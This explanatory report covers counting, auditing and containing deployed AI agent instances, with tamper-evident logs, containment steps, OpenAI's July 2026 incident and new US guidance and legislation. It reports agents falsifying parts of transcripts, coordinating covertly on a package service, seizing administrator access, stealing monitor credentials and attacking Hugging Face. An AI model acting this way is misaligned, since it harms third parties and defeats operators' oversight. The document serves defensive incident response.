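A listing can also be wrong if an instance moves between regions during the count. Suppose the retailer lists the instances running in Europe at 15:00:00, instance 7f3a moves from Europe to Asia at 15:00:20, and the retailer lists those in Asia at 15:00:40. The total then includes 7f3a twice. If the retailer had listed Asia first, 7f3a would have been missing from both lists.

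In 1985, K. Mani Chandy and Leslie Lamport published a solution that lets several computers record their combined state without stopping work or sharing a clock. The retailer's three regional orchestrators would use it as follows.

1. Europe saves its list of instances. Before sending anything else, it sends a special message called a marker to North America and to Asia.
2. When another region receives its first marker, it immediately saves its own list and sends a marker to each of the other two.
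3. After saving its list, each region also notes any hand-over that arrives from a region whose marker hasn't reached it yet. Those instances were in transit.
4. When every region has received a marker from both of the others, the three lists and the notes together form the snapshot.

If Europe hands over 7f3a after sending its marker, the marker reaches Asia first and Asia saves its list before 7f3a arrives, so only Europe's list includes 7f3a. If Europe hands over 7f3a before saving its list, 7f3a reaches Asia before Europe's marker does. It then appears on Asia's list, or in Asia's notes if a marker from North America had already prompted Asia to save its list. In every case the snapshot counts 7f3a once.

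The three lists may date from slightly different times, so the snapshot might not match the deployment at any single moment. It is still *consistent*, meaning the system could have passed through that state, with no instance arriving before it left.

The method works only if every link delivers all its messages in the order they were sent, no participant crashes before the snapshot is complete, and every participant runs the procedure. Three orchestrators under one company's control can meet these requirements, and their snapshot needs six markers. If all 30,000 instances took part and each had a link to every other, the snapshot would need almost 900 million markers. The snapshot can't include the clones on developers' laptops because they would not take part.

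For most audits, the ledger's record for a past time is accurate enough. A snapshot is worth the extra work if instances often move between regions, or if the retailer has to show that no instance was left out of the count because it moved.

### Records an instance can't rewrite

All these methods assume that nobody has altered the records. An instance that keeps its own log can omit entries or record false ones because of a fault, an attacker's instruction or its own attempt to pass a test. After the July incident, Wijk and colleagues found that agents had successfully falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts evaluated.

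Biometric Update reported that NIST's tenets call for an audit trail that the agent can't alter. In practice, this means other systems have to write the records. The orchestrator logs starts and ends, the identity service logs credentials, and the gateway logs digests and changes. The log should be on separate machines, and neither the account the instance runs under nor the staff who run the agents should have permission to edit or delete anything there.

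When several components keep records, a missing record also shows up as a disagreement between them. For example, the gateway may have passed 40 requests from instance 7f3a while the orchestrator has no record of starting it.

A tamper-evident log also shows whether anyone has changed the records later. Malkapuram and colleagues propose one for agents' actions. Their design follows the public logs of website certificates and works in four steps.

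1. The log puts each record into a standard form and computes its digest.
2. It joins these digests in pairs and computes a digest of each pair, then does the same with the results until only one digest, the root, is left. The two formulas are record digest = H(0, record) and pair digest = H(1, left, right), where H is the digest function. The leading 0 or 1 prevents anyone from passing off a pair of digests as a record.
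3. At regular intervals the log signs a statement called a tree head, which contains the number of records, the root, the time and a counter that only goes up.
4. An auditor keeps the tree heads. The log can later give an inclusion proof, which shows that a record is in the tree, or a consistency proof, which shows that today's log is an earlier one with records added at the end.

Suppose the auditor has a tree head from 15:00 that covers 8,000 records. That night, someone deletes the start record of 7f3a to bring the total back under the limit. The deletion changes the root, so the log can no longer produce a valid consistency proof against the 15:00 tree head. The auditor learns that someone has altered the history, even if no copy of the deleted record survives.

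A record is protected against undetected removal only once the log signs a tree head that covers it. If the log signs every ten minutes, someone who controls it could remove a nine-minute-old record without breaking any proof. The operator could also keep two versions of the log and show the auditor the cleaner one. To catch this, the log can send its tree heads to several outside parties, who compare what they receive.

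An intact log can still be missing events that nobody recorded. Malkapuram and colleagues have each agent record its own actions, so a faulty instance could skip one and make the count wrong. Their log would suit the retailer better if the orchestrator recorded when each instance starts and ends.

### Reporting the count

A count needs a time, a scope, a range and the number of instances that nobody has explained. The retailer might report the following, with all figures invented:

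> At 15:00 UTC on 2 November 2026, between 966 and 987 instances of the support agent were running on the company's servers in Europe, North America and Asia. The count includes idle instances and sub-agents, but not dormant sessions or instances on staff computers. Twenty-five instances are unexplained, of which 21 are silent and 4 have no start record.

The retailer has at least 966 instances running: 962 that it confirmed and 4 that it found on its hosts without a start record. If all 21 silent instances are also running, the total is 987. That is still below the limit of 1,000, so the retailer can state that it kept within the limit on those servers.

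The four instances without a start record are certainly running, so their unrecorded starts matter more than their number suggests. If late end records account for 18 of the silent instances by 15:30, the retailer can publish a revised range of 966 to 969, but the four will still be unexplained. The retailer should keep the original report so that an auditor can see what it knew at the time.

People who repeat a number often drop its scope first. CNA gave Anthropic's figure as "about 30,000" agents on Anthropic's main internal platform. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, wrote "over 30,000" at the company, which changes the estimate to a minimum and widens the scope from one platform to the whole company. Mint called the platform the "most-used" internal one, which implies that there are others, and the figure would not include agents on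 those.

The date of a count also matters, because usage can grow quickly. In *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, Rai reports that the value of Anthropic's internal use of Claude, at the prices it charges customers, rose more than 250-fold between January and September 2026, roughly doubling every month. Usage can rise without more agents, since each agent may be doing more work. But if the number of agents had grown at the same rate, the 30,000 agents in August would have become about 60,000 in September.

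Outsiders may eventually be able to check such figures. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal systems and data, and that they will monitor measurements of this kind.

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, shows how far a published count can be from the number of running instances. In early 2026 it claimed 1.5 million registered agents. The security company Wiz found the site's database open to anyone on the internet. The database did contain 1.5 million registrations, but they belonged to only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each, according to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*. The site did not limit how fast people could register agents, so anyone could have added a million with a short program.

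Many of those registered agents may never have run, and others may have had several instances using the same key. Fortune (2026) reported that Moltbook couldn't check whether an agent was an AI or, in the words of Gal Nagli of Wiz, "just a human with a script". Counting the 17,000 owners doesn't give the number of instances either, because one person could run many.

Even a careful count of Moltbook's records would have been doubtful, because outsiders could change them. Wiz was able to edit live posts, both before and after the site's first fix blocked access to its sensitive tables.

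## Handling mismatches and confirming that agents have stopped

The retailer's count on 2 November included four instances that had no start record. Suppose its staff investigate that afternoon and find that two are on a host that lost its connection to the log for a minute, so their records never arrived. An engineer started the third by hand to test a fix and forgot to register it. The fourth is running under an account that nobody recognises, and it has looked up 900 orders in the past ten minutes. Stopping the first two would interrupt two customers needlessly, but leaving the fourth running overnight could expose thousands of people's addresses.

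### Sorting mismatches by likely cause

| Likely cause | What staff see | First response |
|---|---|---|
| The registry is out of date | The instance matches an approval that nobody entered | Find the dated approval, correct the entry and leave the instance running |
| A stale instance | An old digest, with a known owner | Refuse to renew its credential and restart it on the approved version |
| Too many copies | Each instance passes its own check, but the total is over the limit | Block new starts and let idle instances end |
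| Unknown owner | No registry entry, and nobody claims the instance | Remove its riskiest tools and set a deadline for finding the owner |
| Signs of intrusion | Unfamiliar accounts, altered logs, or a credential in use on the wrong machine | Contain the instance at once, save the evidence and call the security team |

Staff should look for signs of intrusion before they try the milder responses, because some of those destroy evidence. For example, restarting a stale instance clears its memory. If an intruder had restored version 7 to use the refund tool, the restart would remove the tool but also erase many of the intruder's traces.

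Costa should accept an out-of-date registry as the explanation for a mismatch only if the approval is dated before the instance started. The explanation is tempting because editing one entry makes the mismatch disappear, but without the date check, every instance that staff found would end up counting as authorised, as with automatic registration.

Staff rarely need to force surplus instances to stop. If Asia has 212 instances against a limit of 200, and about ten end each minute, blocking new starts brings the total back to the limit in a little over a minute. Staff still have to find out why the orchestrator let the extra 12 start.

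The deadline for finding an instance's unknown owner depends on what the instance can do. Staff can take a day if it only reads public help pages, but should take perhaps 15 minutes if it can email customers. If they haven't found the owner by the deadline, they should suspend the instance, which is often the quickest way to find the owner.

### Stopping at once or waiting

An instance's memory may contain the only record of the instructions it was following, and ending the process usually erases that memory. Running the agent again may not recreate that record, because AI systems can produce different outputs under similar conditions, a problem ExecutiveGov reported from NIST's May workshop. The host can pause the process and copy its memory before ending it. Staff should then revoke the credentials in the copy and keep the copy where nobody can resume it by accident.

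Stopping authorised work also has a cost. Suppose a support instance does work worth 50p a minute, and a compromised one could pay out £240 a minute in false refunds. Stopping an instance is worthwhile if:

probability that it is compromised × harm per minute > value of its work per minute

With these invented figures, the retailer should stop any instance with more than about a 0.2% chance of being compromised. If the payment service first refuses all refunds, leaving harm of about £2 a minute, the threshold rises to 25%. Blocking one dangerous action could therefore let hundreds of doubtful instances keep working while staff check them.

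The calculation is useful only if staff can estimate the most harm an agent could do. They can't do that for an agent that may be breaking into another company, so they should stop it immediately. Stopping an instance by mistake is also easier to undo than leaving it running by mistake, since staff can restart it but can't recall an email it has sent.

Poor records make unnecessary stops more likely. Japan's AI Safety Institute warns that failing to grasp the scope of an incident could lead to "excessive system-wide suspension". For example, because the retailer's 450 European instances share a credential, it might have to stop all of them to be sure of stopping one.

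People may also be too slow to make the decision. Participants in NIST's workshop warned that automated attacks and agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The retailer could agree on thresholds in advance and let a program suspend any instance that crosses one. The instance that made 900 order lookups would probably have crossed a limit of 50 a minute within its first minute or two.

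### The order of containment

Suppose staff decide to contain that instance, which the host lists as c4e8.

1. Block new starts. Staff change the orchestrator's declaration, pause schedules and incoming triggers, and stop other agents from launching it as a sub-agent. Otherwise a replacement could appear before they finish.
2. Revoke its credentials, including any token it obtained with them. This also cuts off copies of the instance that staff haven't found, if they use the same credentials.
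3. Cut its network access at a firewall outside the host. An instance that has taken over its host could undo a rule set there.
4. Save its memory and stop the process. Staff then follow the parent identifiers to its sub-agents and do the same to them.
5. Remove what it left behind, such as scheduled jobs, accounts, queued messages, stored keys and files at outside services. Staff copy each item as evidence before deleting it.
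6. Confirm each step through a source other than the system that carried it out.

Revoking credentials comes before stopping the process because an agent may be active in more places than its own host. The NIST workshop's participants said that isolating one host may not be enough when an agent can use several tools and connected services. If c4e8 had started a job at a cloud provider, stopping c4e8 would leave the job running, but revoking c4e8's credential might end the job's access.

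Staff should complete the first four steps within minutes. OpenAI found that, during training, the models involved in its July incident were especially likely to probe their surroundings when the expected tools or internet access didn't work. An instance that has lost its credentials but is still running might also look for another way in. If an instance is doing damage, staff should cut its network access first and then go back to the first step.

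### Confirming the stop from another source

An orchestrator may list instance c4e8 as "terminated" when it has only sent the instruction to stop. If the host is unreachable, the process could still be running, so staff need evidence from another source that it has stopped.

| What staff need to confirm | System that did it | Independent evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new can start | Orchestrator | A test start fails, and the hosts show no new processes |
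| The old credentials no longer work | Identity service | The order and payment services refuse a test call that uses them |
| The instance has no network access | Firewall | The model gateway and outside services log no further requests |
| The process has ended | Orchestrator | The host's own list of processes |
| Nothing is left behind | Response team | A new search by people who didn't do the clean-up |

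An independent source also needs its own credentials. On 19 July, agents inside OpenAI's systems read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of the monitoring tool that had raised an alert less than three hours earlier. Anyone with such credentials might be able to mislead the tool, so its reports alone wouldn't be enough to confirm that the agents had stopped.

Logs that show no further requests are good evidence that an instance has stopped only if it would have made some by then had it still been running. If a running instance contacts its model at random, on average once every *m* minutes, the chance that it makes no contact for *t* minutes is e^(−t/m). An instance that averages one contact every ten minutes has a 0.25% chance of making no contact for an hour. For one that averages one contact a day, the chance is 96%, and it falls below 0.1% only after a week. This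 formula doesn't apply to an instance on a fixed schedule, so the retailer should keep watching until after the nightly job's usual run time of two in the morning.

### How OpenAI responded in July 2026

OpenAI had to clean up after its own agents twice in July 2026. Most of what follows comes from OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August. OpenAI hired CrowdStrike and other advisers to validate key findings. Wijk and colleagues investigated the agents independently but did not examine the company's response.

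OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of their safeguards switched off and each agent in an environment meant to isolate it. Many workloads shared one credential for an internal service that supplied software packages. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about activity inside the research network. Responders traced the activity to a hacking evaluation whose agents were leaving each other messages on the package service. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. The activity may have looked less serious than it was because its source and purpose were known.

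Heavy use by the agents made the service unavailable late on 4 July. The next day, responders found an unauthorised user and other signs that someone had gained administrator control of the service. They took it offline, saved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. By early on 6 July, the rebuilt service was running and new workloads no longer received the shared credential. But the incident response leaders didn't know about the message board or understand how much communication between agents mattered.

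Hacking evaluations resumed on 7 July. Agents reached the public internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July and set up a new message board that afternoon. The clean-up had blocked the weakness the agents used in June, but they found another. It also couldn't undo what the models had learned. The model responsible for most of the activity had been in training while the earlier message board and internet access were available, and OpenAI later found that its training had reinforced unsanctioned communication.

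The evaluations that started on 8 July launched tens of thousands of agents. Wijk and colleagues later found that about 1,200 of them used the message board and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's responders didn't know this yet. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

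Another alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. The same day, agents using a different internal model found a signing key that earlier agents had left in readable storage and used it to regain administrator access. As long as the key worked, they could create new administrator credentials, so deleting accounts one by one would not have kept them out.

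In the first hours of 20 July, responders stopped six pods and removed 22 administrator accounts, all of which agents had created. They also disabled 311 package repositories that agents had used for messages. OpenAI blocked the evaluation from restarting, cut off outbound network access for the research workloads and later removed the package service from that environment.

Saving evidence helped OpenAI understand what had happened. Responders preserved files from an outside account that the agents had used for storage, and found Hugging Face credentials among them. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials after its own break-in, which suggested that the two companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI might have taken longer to find the connection if it had deleted the files.

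By 23 July, staff had reported that all workloads using that family of models were shut down. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and the models derived from it. But on 29 July, it shut down one more checkpoint (a saved version of a model) from the same family. This checkpoint had been receiving little traffic, which makes a checkpoint easy to miss in traffic logs. A list of the models loaded on each server would have been a better check.

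### What an inventory would have changed

An inventory of each instance's model, agent type and task would probably have helped most from 19 July onwards. Responders could have selected every instance that used the affected family of models, which should have included the quiet checkpoint from the start if someone had recorded its family. Searching only for the main model's name would have missed agents using the other internal model or GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Searching by task would have found agents working on the same evaluation, whatever their model.

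Comparing the inventory with a registry might also have exposed the six pods, because agents had created them without anyone's approval.

The inventory would have been much less useful before the attack. OpenAI had launched all 1,200 agents itself, on models and tasks it had chosen, so they would have looked authorised. A list of instances doesn't show whether they are messaging each other, and it wouldn't have included the 22 accounts or the leftover key, which aren't instances. On 27 June responders already knew which evaluation was responsible, so a rule that unsanctioned communication is a reason to stop would have been more useful to them than the inventory. OpenAI is now developing rules on which behaviours staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents.

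OpenAI also said it was building a company-wide tool to find and halt evaluations by workload type, agent type or task. The tool was still in development on 26 August. A customer or auditor who wants to rely on it should ask OpenAI whether it is in use and how long it took to stop everything in the latest drill. OpenAI's description doesn't list model as a search category, so finding a stray checkpoint might still require a separate search.

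OpenAI now pages staff at any hour for its most severe alerts and expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI says its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It made this claim after studying the incident, so the claim is weaker evidence than a test on new incidents would be.

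### The ten practices from NIST, NSA and CISA

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for an "SI control incident". In such an incident, an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes the practices in five stages.

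| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and apply technical controls. 2. Prepare staff and the organisation to respond. |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity. 4. Test and secure the monitors. |
| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence. 6. Shut down the unwanted activity. |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before agents resume. |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties. 9. Notify the government. 10. Share information publicly. |

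The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test advanced agents, but a retailer can use them too. The definition excludes actions caused by an attacker's instructions. For example, if a customer's email tricked the support agent into revealing an address, the agencies would treat the action as instructed, and the retailer would handle it as an ordinary security incident.

Under the sixth practice, operators automatically shut down the affected agent's run and pause similar agents. According to Clubic's *Que faire si l'IA part en vrille ?*, how far the pause extends depends on the incident's severity. The retailer therefore has some room to keep authorised work going after a minor incident.

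The seventh practice is the most useful for deciding when to restart. The operator rebuilds the system from verified copies of the model, software and tool settings, and repairs or reports any weakness the agent exploited. It then checks that monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work. It can also replay the agent's actions to see whether the stronger controls would have caught them. Finally, it records the decision to restart and the remaining risk. The agencies recommend that agents resume only if senior leadership is satisfied with that risk, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

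Replaying the June activity might not have prevented OpenAI's restart on 7 July. OpenAI had blocked the routes the agents used in June, and three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed on 6 July. A replay would probably have passed, because the agents used a different weakness two days later. Having people and AI systems attack the new controls before the restart, which the agencies also recommend, would have been more useful. The agencies add that recovery from a training incident shouldn't reinforce the unwanted behaviour, which is relevant to a model that had learned to use a message board.

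Parnes (2026), a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed. The criticism is too strong if it means that the agencies forgot about victims, because under the eighth practice, operators should notify anyone whose systems an agent compromised, even if they weren't its final target, and share timelines and transcripts with them.

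But an operator can notify victims only after it discovers the problem. Hugging Face disclosed its break-in four days before OpenAI told it that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible. A company in this position needs its own logs, which the agent doesn't write, and a way to contain an intruder without the operator's help. The ten practices are less useful for this.

According to National Law Review, the practices, though voluntary, will probably become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably. MeriTalk reported that NIST also plans to update its main guide to incident response and is considering a separate part on harm from misuse, malfunction or other unintended actions.

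### The proposed AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US Congress, would make some of these measures compulsory for the largest developers. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its incident. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security could order developers to slow, suspend or shut down a system that could cause catastrophic harm.

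Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* reports that the bill would generally cover systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power, provided the company offers the system to outside users and earns at least $500 million a year from it. An emergency order could follow if a system sabotaged an instruction to shut down or hid its actions from monitors, or if its unintended conduct caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The order would have to be proportionate, so officials might start by restricting access or disabling one capability.

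The company would carry out the order itself. It would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify affected users where possible, and confirm that it had taken the required measures. Federal officials could then use audits, operational data and on-site inspections to check that the system had stopped, so they wouldn't have to rely on the company's word.

The retailer is too small for the bill to cover, but an order to its model provider could still affect it. Officials could require the provider to move customers to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. All 1,000 support instances might then run on a model that Costa never approved. She could prepare by testing a fallback model and adding it to the registry.

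The bill might not have applied to the July incident. The main model was an internal prototype that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the bill excludes structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026).

On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu and Brett Guthrie, a Republican congressman who also supports a kill switch, said in October that they hoped for action on AI before the new Congress takes office on 3 January, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*. If the bill doesn't pass by then, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control the new Congress and might get help from some Republicans, but President Trump has resisted anything that could hinder the industry, according to Associated Press'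 *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).
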